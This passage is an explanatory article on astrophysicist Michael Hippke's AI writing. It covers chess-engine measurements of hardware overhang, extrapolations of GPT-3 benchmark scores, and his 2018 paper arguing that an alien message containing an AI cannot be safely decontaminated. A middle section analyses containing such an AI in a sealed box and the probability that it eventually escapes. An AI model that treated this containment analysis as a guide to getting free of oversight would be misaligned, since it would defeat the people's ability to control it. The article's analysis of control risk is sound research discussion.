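# Michael Hippke on hardware overhang and the physical limits of AI computing

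## Who Michael Hippke is, and the 2018 paper on AI in messages from space

Michael Hippke is an astrophysicist affiliated with Sonneberg Observatory in Germany who also writes about how fast artificial intelligence improves and what might limit it. In his best-known work on AI, Hippke examines how much of the progress in computer chess came from faster machines and how much from better programs. His other pieces cover language models, the energy computing needs, and an AI that reaches Earth in a message from another civilisation.

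Astrophysics is a spare-time pursuit for Hippke, a self-described "gentleman scientist." Hippke's large output includes a method for finding small planets as they cross in front of their stars, and a long series of papers on interstellar communication. In *Interstellar Communication*, the slides for a talk at the European Space Agency, Hippke counted 16 papers on interstellar communication and travel. Several of them are about physical limits, such as the maximum number of bits a single photon can carry. Physical limits are also a recurring subject in Hippke's writing on AI.

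That writing appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, under the account name "hippke". The astronomer uses the same handle in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (Hippke, 2019), which lists "@hippke" beside the Sonneberg address and a visiting position at the Berkeley SETI Research Center. Because the surname is so rare, the shared handle is good evidence that the account is his, though weaker than a signed statement.

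The AI posts began in the summer of 2020 with *Predictions for GPT-N*, in which Hippke extrapolated the test scores of the language model GPT-3. *Measuring hardware overhang*, the chess study, followed in August and used tests Hippke had run in 2019. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, also from 2020, concerns the physical limits of computing, and Hippke wrote another post on energy and AI takeoff. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, posted in July 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for a fuller version of the chess experiment. Hippke answered with two more chess posts, on 15 and 16 July.

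### Hardware, algorithms and overhang

An AI system can improve because it gets more computing power, or because its software makes better use of the power it has. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. One way to measure it is to compare how much computation older and newer programs need to reach the same level of performance, which is how Christiano framed the question for chess. A reader of Hippke's energy post gave an example from image recognition, citing OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose 44-fold in seven years.

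In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* for the opposite view of how much such gains matter. Hippke read Sutton as crediting growing computation with orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement, and clever algorithms with a factor of two or less.

The answer matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and for how fast that happens. New chips need factories that take years to build, but a better algorithm can spread to existing machines about as fast as people can copy a file. So if algorithms can still improve a lot, a sudden jump in ability is easier to imagine.

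That possibility is called hardware overhang, and Hippke used the term in two senses within a single paragraph. In the main sense, enough computing power already exists for some ability and only better algorithms are missing. *Computing Overhang*, a LessWrong reference entry, gives nearly the same definition. The chess tests measure overhang in this sense, since they estimate how early a modern program could have beaten the world champion on the machines of the day.

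Hippke's other use of the term concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. Such a system may take a lot of computation to build and little to run. Suppose a laboratory trains one on 10,000 machines, and a single machine is enough to run a copy. When training ends, the laboratory can run 10,000 copies, and more if it can borrow other people's computers. Hippke noted that creating a neural network already takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it, and saw in this asymmetry "a risk of exponential speed-up".

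The many-copies meaning has a good claim to be the older of the two in AI forecasting. In *Hardware overhang* (2018), the research group AI Impacts defined the term as a situation where the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. devrandom (2024) adopted that definition in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* and estimated that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies at once. Other writers mean something else. *Taboo compute overhang*, another LessWrong post, suggests reserving the phrase for how far the largest training runs could quickly grow, and advises people to define it whenever they use it.

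Either kind of overhang can be smaller than a count of the world's computers suggests. Hippke pointed out that AGI might depend on specialised chips or very large memories. In that case older machines would be useless, and takeoff would have to wait for factories to make suitable hardware.

### A message that needs a computer

Before any of these posts, Hippke had written about the dangers of advanced AI in the context of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory had proposed in 2004 and 2006 that astronomers should "decontaminate" any signal they receive and study it on isolated machines. Hippke and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, replied in a three-page paper, *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), that nobody can decontaminate a signal with certainty.

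Some messages raise no technical problem. A short threat could cause panic and a longer text could demoralise its readers, but only through their meaning. Pictures are almost as simple. Hippke and Learned's example is a practice puzzle by the astronomer René Heller, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, so the reader can guess that the bits form seven black-and-white images of 359 by 757 pixels, then print the images and study them on paper.

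A sender would, however, have good reason to compress a long message with technical diagrams, equations and algorithms. Decompressing it would require running a program with perhaps billions of steps, far too many to carry out by hand. Even TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use to print formulas, is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform. Reading such a message by machine therefore amounts to running code from an unknown author.

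This step is weaker for a file that human software only displays, because the sender would have to know that software to attack it. Cooper (2026) makes this point about computer viruses in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, arguing that a civilisation hundreds of light years away cannot know our operating systems. But a sender who included instructions for running the program would not need to know our computers, and Hippke and Learned's central example is a message of this kind.

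Hippke and Learned assert that the technical risks cannot be assessed before the code is run, but they offer little proof. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy (2020) applies to AI safety in *On Controllability of AI*, gives their claim some support. Under the theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and harmlessness would be such a property. Engineers can still prove particular programs safe, especially small ones that they wrote with the proof in mind. They are unlikely to manage this for a huge program that was written by strangers and learns as it runs.

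*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) makes a parallel argument about space probes that might meet an alien AI. It concludes that nobody could prove in general that the probe's dealings with such an AI are safe. The range of possible AI designs is also so large that the alien system would be unlikely to share human values.

### Containment over time

If inspection fails, the remaining option is isolation. Hippke and Learned imagine a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI. In their scenario, a small government group runs the program on a sealed computer on the moon, with bombs ready to end the experiment at any moment. Writers on AI safety call this arrangement an AI box, or an oracle AI if the system may only answer questions.

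Hippke and Learned have more doubts about the people outside the box than about the box itself. Running the AI is pointless unless somebody talks to it, and those people can make mistakes or change their minds, as can voters and governments. Hippke and Learned assume that the chance of release in any given period is never zero, and conclude that "the AI will be free at some point of time".

A constant chance does have that effect. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of release in each year that it is still contained. The probability that it remains contained after *n* years is then 0.99^*n*. The probability of release reaches about 50% after 69 years, 63% after a century, and more than 99% after 500 years. With a smaller constant chance, release takes longer but still becomes nearly certain.

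However, the conclusion does not follow from "non-zero in every period", which is a weaker premise than "constant". The outcome depends on the sum of the yearly chances. Release is certain in the long run if that sum grows without bound, but the AI may stay contained for ever if the sum stays finite and no single year makes release certain. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and halves every year because the keepers keep improving their methods. The yearly chances then add up to 2%, and the AI has a 98% probability of never getting out.

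Even if release is certain, it can take an extremely long time. If the chance of release is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit, so release is eventually certain. Yet the probability of release within the first century is only about 5%, and it takes some 10^43 years to reach 63%.

Uncertainty about the box has a similar effect. An observer might think it equally likely that the box is perfect and that it fails at a rate of 1% a year. That observer would see a non-zero chance of release every year, but would never put the total probability above one half.

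It is unclear whether the yearly chance would fall. It might rise if vigilance faded or public pressure grew, as Hippke and Learned's remarks about democracies and dictatorships suggest. A stronger reply to them is that nobody has to run the experiment indefinitely. At 1% a year, the risk over ten years is just under 10%, and their own design includes the means of ending the experiment. Their argument still rules out a guarantee of safety, and it is a strong reason against any open-ended run in which the yearly chance does not fall fast.

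### The advice to read the message anyway

Releasing the AI might not cause a disaster. Hippke and Learned write that a superior AI might become more powerful than humanity and regard people as irrelevant, "or maybe not". They also write that the sender might be friendly, and consider this perhaps much more likely. If one message in 10,000 carried a dangerous AI, the risk per message would be at most one in 10,000, even if the AI were certain to be released.

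The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, even though avoiding all risk would require destroying every complex one. They judge the risk "very small (but not zero)" and the potential benefit very large. They give no figures for either, so their advice is a judgment and does not follow from the argument about containment. As a courtesy to whoever receives humanity's own broadcasts, they suggest sending plain text, pictures and music in simple formats, and never code.

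The Independent reported only the paper's sterner conclusion, that it would be safest to discard such messages unread. Destroying a message might not be possible, because amateurs around the world could record a repeating signal, and the declaration of principles that SETI researchers follow asks discoverers to share their recordings. Michael Garrett, the astronomer who leads the revision of that declaration, told Cooper that the concern is legitimate and that a quarantined download would probably always carry some risk of an outside connection. The draft of the new declaration calls for safe handling and secure storage of data but, by Garrett's account, does not expressly address the danger of the content.

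Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later quoted two of the paper's stronger statements, on decontamination and quarantine, in a survey of evidence from many fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell making the obvious objection, that human engineers design their AI and can build safety into it. Russell thinks "our chances of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space are roughly zero" but denies that this is the task we face.

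Yampolskiy answers that most developers do not put safety first, so the first AGI would probably be as arbitrary as an alien one. He puts the probability at about 91%, based on comparing some 100 people at a safety workshop with more than 10,000 at the main conference and counting each safety researcher ten times. This is a very rough way to estimate who will build the first AGI. He also holds that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake. By that standard, Hippke and Learned would have to destroy the message they encourage people to read.

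## Running modern chess engines on old computers, and old engines on new ones

Chess is well suited to testing hardware overhang because strength and computation are both easy to measure. Strength is measured in Elo, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score. With a draw worth half a point, a player rated 100 Elo higher should take about 64% of the points, rising to 76% at 200 Elo and 91% at 400. A rating only has meaning within the group of players whose games produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which studies chess engines written by AI agents, warns that engine rating lists and human ratings use the same units but are not on the same scale.

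Computation is the number of positions, or nodes, that an engine examines before each move. It equals the engine's speed multiplied by its thinking time. An engine given a tenth of the time therefore plays roughly as it would on a machine a tenth as fast, so testing it at 1994 speeds doesn't require a computer from 1994.

### Kasparov's level on a desktop computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke wanted to know how small a machine could have done this with later software. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, he ran 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish 8 (SF8), a leading engine from 2016, played slowed copies of itself and a series of older engines. The matches against older engines tied the results to known ratings. He then used old benchmarks to convert each speed into MIPS (millions of instructions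 per second), and a list of processors to match each MIPS figure to a year.

SF8 fell to 2850 Elo, about Kasparov's rating, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop computer running SF8 could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its maximum, or two to three orders of magnitude. These figures match only at the low end. If speed doubles every 18 months, it rises by a factor of 100 in ten years, but a factor of 1,000 takes 15 years. The overhang varies with the date. It is about 1.5 orders of magnitude for engines from around 2000, and it shrinks again for the 386 machines of the 1980s, which were too slow to do much with any program.

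Converting to MIPS overstates how fast old computers run chess engines relative to new ones. Benchmarks that Hippke later quoted to a reader imply that a 150 MHz Pentium examines about 20 nodes per second for each MIPS, and a modern Ryzen processor about 47. This 2.4-fold difference equals nearly two years of progress and is well above the maximum error of 50% that Hippke had allowed for.

The post also mistakenly says that Elo rises roughly with the square of compute. Its graph shows a straight line with compute on a logarithmic axis, which means that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling of compute then adds the same number of points, whereas under a square law it would quadruple the rating. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports the logarithmic pattern for programs from 1957 to 2019, with ten times the computing power going with 242 more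 points, or about 73 per doubling. Those points include the effect of better software, which arrived along with the faster machines. For a single engine, each doubling adds fewer points as speed increases. In Hippke's 2020 data, SF8 gained 309 points from the first doubling and 32 from the last.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, performed worse on old hardware. It reached about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level SF8 reached with half the compute. Hippke found that Leela's strength also fell faster as machines slowed down, especially without graphics processors, and that a large network might not run on an old machine at all. Even a better result would have left a gap in the argument, because the network has to be trained first, and nobody in the 1990s had the computers for that.

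### The 2021 rerun and the problem of dates

Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 and published the steps in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The starting point was a rating from CCRL, a group of testers who publish rating lists for engines. SF8 had 3302 Elo on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor, where it examines about 777,000 nodes per second. Forty moves in 15 minutes leave 22.5 seconds for each move, so the calculation is:

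777,000 nodes per second × 22.5 seconds ≈ 17.5 million nodes per move

Hippke then played SF8 against a copy with half as much compute, and went on halving.

| Thousand nodes per move | Elo | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
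| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

Halving SF8's compute eight times, to 1/256 of the original, lowers its rating from 3302 to 2802. It reaches Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move.

The results in the lower half of the table are erratic. Losses jump from 53 to 175 and then fall to 86, although Hippke played 1,000 games per step there, and chance alone should move such a result by only a dozen points or so. The cause may be the thinking times, which had shrunk to hundredths of a second per move.

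The starting point also contains a small error. The 15-minute limit is for a much faster Intel processor. On the Athlon, CCRL allowed 40 minutes, or 46.6 million nodes per move. SF8's rating at 17.5 million nodes should therefore be lower than 3302, but only by about 20 points because the curve is so flat at the top.

On the new graph, SF8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, compared with 1994 hardware in the graph's first version. PC engines of the time reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was still around ten years. Hippke thought the new dates were closer to reality because they came from measured node speeds instead of MIPS.

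However, the date depends heavily on how much time the engine gets per move. By Hippke's own benchmarks, a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 needs 83 seconds to examine 83,000 nodes, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 needs 13 seconds, and a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 needs 0.7 seconds. The calibration used 22.5 seconds per move, which is enough for the 1995 Pentium to examine more than 83,000 nodes, so the date falls before 1995. The date would be 1997 only if the engine had one to three seconds per move, depending on which processor represents that year.

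Kasparov and Deep Blue had two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes per move. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* gives the same limit for the Swedish list from which Hippke took each year's engines. With three minutes per move, even the 386 is fast enough in theory, and the gap grows to 17 years, from 1989 to 2006. I would not take 1989 literally, because a 386 had very little memory and SF8 would not run on it without changes.

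The ratings are also uncertain. If the human and engine scales differ by 100 points at this level, the date for SF8 moves by about a year, and the date for the engines of the time moves by nearly three because programs gained only about 38 points a year on average. Matches between versions of one engine also exaggerate rating differences, so the slowed SF8 was probably stronger than its rating in the table. On balance, ten years looks like a low estimate.

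### Old engines on new computers

Another weakness in such comparisons is that a recent engine may look superior largely because its programmers wrote it for fast machines. Paul Christiano asked about this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

Christiano proposed two matches to separate these causes. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much compute the old engine needs to win. If the new engine can win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware, then software has improved 100-fold at the old level of play, and the rest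 of the 10,000-fold difference reflects adaptation. Christiano offered $10,000 for a clean version of the whole experiment and expected to give Hippke $1,000 for the 2020 work, which had covered the first half.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested Stockfish against Rebel 6, from a family of engines that had won a world championship in 1992. Fritz, the strongest commercial engine of 1997, was the obvious choice, but versions from before 2001 do not work with modern testing tools. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel.

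This result gives only a rough minimum for the gap. By the standard Elo formula, an engine that is 1,130 points weaker should still draw about three games in 1,000, so Rebel was probably at least that far behind. Measuring the gap properly would have taken many more games, and Hippke was on holiday without a good computer.

A smaller test compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those years, good processors for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million to 78 million nodes per second. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Eight times the compute closed 189 points of the gap between them.

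The whole gap was 379 points on the CCRL list, which includes many engines, and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests of its own versions against each other. Hippke divided 189 by each figure, got 50% and 30%, and concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the other 50–70%.

This division wrongly counts the hardware gain as part of the 379 points. CCRL adjusts the thinking time on each tester's machine so that every engine gets the equivalent of the same processor. It does the same for its list of fast games, as Ferdy explains in *CCRL Blitz conditions*. The 379 points therefore come from software alone, and the 189 points from hardware are additional. The total gain is 568 points, a third of which came from hardware.

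Counting in doublings gives nearly the same answer. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of eight is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings. If the team's own figure of 631 points also comes from equal hardware, hardware's share drops to 23%. The corrected share for algorithms is therefore somewhere between 60% and 80%, which is higher than most of Hippke's range.

The factor of 32 that Hippke measured directly is plausible. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency with a formula in which every 143 points multiply efficiency by *e*, about 2.72. Under this formula, 379 points equal a factor of 14 and 631 points a factor of 83, and Hippke's 32 lies between them.

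But Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer ones would give similar results. Some of the software gain also depends on hardware. Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network since version 12, released in 2020, and *Estimating Idea Production* shows a sudden jump in efficiency at that point. Training the network takes computing power that the node count does not include, so Christiano had wanted to use an earlier version.

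Other possible distortions are smaller. Hippke estimated that databases of solved endgames are worth about 50 points. Opening books and extra memory add very little.

### Better software, or software for bigger machines?

Christiano later used graphs from Hippke to compare SF8 with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer championship. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about 1/50 of the compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's compute by far more than a factor of 1,000. So at the 1995 level of play, hardware progress mattered several times as much as software progress. At the 2015 level, software progress mattered more, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old program to that level.

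This is good evidence that the value of new software depends on the scale at which people measure it. A 50-fold gain over roughly 20 years is about 22% a year, while Stockfish's 32-fold gain over eight years is 54% a year. Adaptation to faster machines could explain part of the difference, and the neural network in Stockfish 13 probably explains some too.

Yet adaptation cannot explain everything. Hippke believed that nobody tunes Stockfish for very low node counts, since developers test it at a few million nodes per move and the main competitions allow many more. SF8 still reached about 2800 Elo with 68,000 nodes per move. Houdini 3, a strong engine from 2013, reached only about 2490 with 64,000, although Hippke had to guess its baseline rating. So the newer program was apparently much better even at node counts nobody had designed it for.

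These factors of 32 and 50 are also far above the factor of two that Hippke took from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. They are weaker evidence against Sutton's main argument, that the methods that win in the long run make good use of growing computation. Chess software looks most valuable at high levels of play, where it has the most computation to use.

### From chess to language models

Several readers doubted that people could learn much about AI from chess. One objected under Christiano's post that chess is a biased sample, because researchers pick it for its long record of steady progress. In other problems a single paper has cut the necessary computation by many orders of magnitude, and in some, such as adding whole numbers, the first sensible method was already close to the best. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that someone who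 studies several fields will predict progress in a new field better than someone who studies none.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Stockfish's ratio of five doublings from algorithms to three from hardware is above that range, partly because desktop processors improved slowly after 2013.

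A reader of the 2020 post raised another objection, which I find harder to answer. Beating Deep Blue with less compute shows that an overhang existed in 1997, but not whether one exists now, since chess programs might already be close to the best possible. Hippke's forecast that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better is therefore an extrapolation from one past case. The posts still found an audience among people who study takeoff. One LessWrong reviewer highlighted the point that algorithmic progress alone implies an overhang worth more than ten years of hardware growth. Another had returned to the reverse test several times for data on takeoff speeds, and wanted to see how many missing chess pieces a stronger engine could make up for.

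Newer work measures algorithmic progress in language models directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They estimated how much the score rises with training compute within families of models that share the same training method, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, compared with roughly 1.5-fold for Stockfish. The range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. They assumed that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of compute, because they lacked the data to test this.

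That assumption is Christiano's question in another form. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the assumption. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates from other papers.

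Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was about eightfold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one that took more compute. Extending the trend to the typical training compute of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. This extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot.

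The choice of baseline matters as much as it did with Fritz. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with one further improvement that makes them twice as efficient at every size. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against plain Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well below the sixfold central estimate of Ho and colleagues, though the two measure performance differently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms have improved more at large scales, perhaps because developers were scaling up compute at the time. If so, a sudden improvement in algorithms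 would help most on the largest machines, and the world's older and smaller computers would add less to an overhang than one would expect from their number.

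## Predicting larger language models from GPT-3's test scores

In the chess studies, Hippke separated the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. *Predictions for GPT-N* examines the effect of model size alone. In 2020, LessWrong readers were debating whether a larger version of GPT-3 would become an "Oracle AI" that reliably answers whatever people ask. Hippke tried to answer this using scores OpenAI had already published.

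The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues gave every version the same tests, with no worked example in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, or with several (few-shot, typically 10 to 100).

### Sorting the curves

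For *Predictions for GPT-N*, Hippke examined how scores on 63 benchmarks, counting sub-types, changed with model size. A formal treatment would use Bayesian model selection, which weighs how well competing formulas explain the data and penalises needless flexibility. Hippke did this for a few tests, comparing a straight line with a polynomial, and judged the rest by eye. Hippke warns that eight measurements leave a lot of uncertainty and that extending the trends over many more orders of magnitude is "dangerous".

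Scores seemed to level off in translation and on ten tests, including HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending for a story or a set of instructions), LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) and PIQA (physical common sense, such as how to find something lost on a carpet). The trend was unclear on seven tests, among them Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) and DROP (reading combined with arithmetic). Scores rose in a straight line on eight, including TriviaQA (quiz questions) and SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests). They rose faster than that on arithmetic and on word puzzles such as anagrams, and moved in irregular steps on two tests of logical inference, ANLI and RTE.

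Hippke concluded that about half the skills would gain little from a larger model, and that size alone was probably not enough for an Oracle AI. The share in his lists is somewhat lower. Counting each of the six translation directions as a test, 16 of 37 level off, or 43%. The lists are also inconsistent. They include three parts of SuperGLUE among the tests that level off, but Hippke extended the suite's average in a straight line to 100%, which it can reach only if every part does.

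These are some of the few-shot scores, in per cent:

| Test | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| PIQA | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

"Linear" must mean that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points, because TriviaQA's curve would bend sharply if plotted against the raw number of parameters. Even in this sense, TriviaQA's few-shot curve is not straight. The score rose 25 points with each of the first two tenfold increases, but only 14 with the final 13-fold increase. The zero-shot curve is much straighter, with gains of 16, 22 and 22 points. So a test's group can depend on how many examples the prompt contains.

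### Ceilings, jumps and translation

One reader objected that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every such curve must eventually flatten. GPT-3 was already near human level or the maximum score on several of the "flat" tests, including LAMBADA. Hippke agreed and asked whether the tests could measure superhuman performance.

The objection matters more for an oracle than the small gains in points suggest, because an oracle's users care about how often it is wrong. GPT-3's HellaSwag score rose by only eight points between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions, but the share of wrong answers fell by more than a quarter, from 28.7% to 20.7%.

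Another reader suggested that scores on the flat tests might later jump, as GPT-3's arithmetic scores seemed to at a certain model size. Hippke answered that a jump is always possible, but that arithmetic hadn't shown one. OpenAI's graph made the rise look sudden, but the scores behind it climbed steeply and continuously.

The same reader thought the translation scores missed most of what GPT-3 could do. BLEU, the usual score, measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. For Romanian to English, it rose only from 37.0 to 39.5 between the two largest versions of GPT-3. But the reader had seen GPT-3 annotate its own translations of Chinese poetry, replace cultural references for a foreign audience, and switch between formal and colloquial Indonesian, a language that made up about 0.06% of the training text. Someone else got gibberish in Russian, possibly because the game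 they used to access GPT-3 was running a smaller model. These anecdotes are good evidence that BLEU misses real abilities, but they don't show how those abilities grow with size.

Hippke and a reader also disagreed about what "half the skills" would be worth. Hippke thought that around $10 million of computing was not much if a company could sell even one of the improved skills, leaving aside the energy bill, which Hippke took up in another post. The reader replied that companies scale up the whole model rather than a single skill, and only need enough of its abilities to improve by enough to cover the cost.

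### Finnveden's forecasts

Later in 2020 Lukas Finnveden, another LessWrong author, made a more careful forecast from the same scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Finnveden did not plot the scores against size, because OpenAI had trained all eight versions of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than the small versions needed. The small versions therefore did unusually well for their size, so the trend across all eight understates what a larger model would gain with suitable training.

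Later research makes this problem look worse, because the usual recommendation is now about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. GPT-3's smallest version had 2,400 and the 13-billion-parameter version had 23, but the largest had fewer than two. The largest was the only one of the eight below the recommended ratio, which probably explains part of the flattening at the right-hand end of Hippke's curves.

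Finnveden plotted accuracy against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in unfamiliar text. Finnveden then used published scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and data, to estimate the amount of training needed to reach each loss. The method works only if models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, whatever their mix of size and data.

Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 stood for guessing and 1 for the best achievable result, and grouped the tests into 11 categories. Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI. Finnveden suspected that scores on the first two rose suddenly because they are narrow tasks with a trick to learn.

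Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves to the scores. A model's scores typically start at the level of guessing, rise quickly for a while, and then slowly approach the maximum. Noisy data make it hard to predict where the slowdown will begin, so Finnveden expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and became more likely than not after five or six orders of magnitude.

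Finnveden cautioned that even perfect scores would not be direct evidence of a superhuman oracle, because none of the tests reaches the limits of human ability. Finnveden still expected a model that good to be useful for customer service and routine work as an assistant.

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, provided the first check in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that its average score was exactly on the S-curve trend. Scores on SuperGLUE were above the trend, those on common sense and reading were on it, and those on completion tasks, Winograd and factual questions were below it. Finnveden didn't read much into the average because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. PaLM also benefited from two years of better methods, so the increase in size alone had probably improved scores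 slightly less than forecast.

Finnveden (2023) later added GPT-4, though OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. By then the curves also reflected PaLM and newer scaling laws. GPT-4 did better than expected on ARC, a set of school science questions, worse on DROP and on the pronoun test WinoGrande, and as expected on HellaSwag. The average was again on trend, but GPT-4's position on the graph depended on an outside estimate of its training compute. In back-tests, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* also found individual tests harder to forecast than averages, though the forecasts still did better than chance.

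### What became of the tests that levelled off

PaLM's results fit Hippke's reading fairly well. Google reported 83.8% on HellaSwag and 89.7% on LAMBADA, only 4.5 and 3.3 points above GPT-3, for a model three times as large. But in 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% on HellaSwag for GPT-4, practically the same as the human score of 95.6%, so language models still had plenty of room to improve on that test in 2020.

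We can't tell from GPT-4 how much of that gain came from size, because OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training method. PaLM 2 is a little more informative. Google describes its largest version, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, as significantly smaller than PaLM and clearly better at a variety of tasks. But it used more training compute, so better methods were not the only cause of the improvement.

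A cleaner comparison is possible with *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tried to predict the scores of the larger ones from the smaller ones. They give their errors both in points and as a percentage of the score, and dividing one by the other yields the approximate average score of the larger models. The GPT-3 figures here are zero-shot:

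| Test | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Krajewski and colleagues, up to 17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.9 | 78.9 | about 80 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 81.0 | about 81 |
| LAMBADA | 72.5 | 76.2 | about 75 |
| TriviaQA | 41.8 | 64.3 | about 42 |

The comparison is rough, because the prompts may differ. Still, the Apple models had about as many parameters and as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, so most of the difference in scores should come from better data and training methods. Those improvements raised the HellaSwag score as much as a 13-fold increase in GPT-3's size did, but they didn't raise the TriviaQA score.

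This supports part of Hippke's division. Recalling facts seems to need a large model, while better training can make up for a smaller size on tests of common sense. Another possible explanation for the TriviaQA result is that a quarter of the training text was code and mathematics, which contain few quiz answers.

Faults in the tests may also flatten a curve. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes HellaSwag questions that contain grammatical errors or make no sense. Errors can make a question harder if they are in the correct answer, or easier if they are in a wrong one. GPT-4's result suggests that such faults did not cap scores near 80%, although a model might also learn to exploit them.

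### One curve or several?

Krajewski and colleagues found that a single formula describes tests from several of Hippke's groups:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

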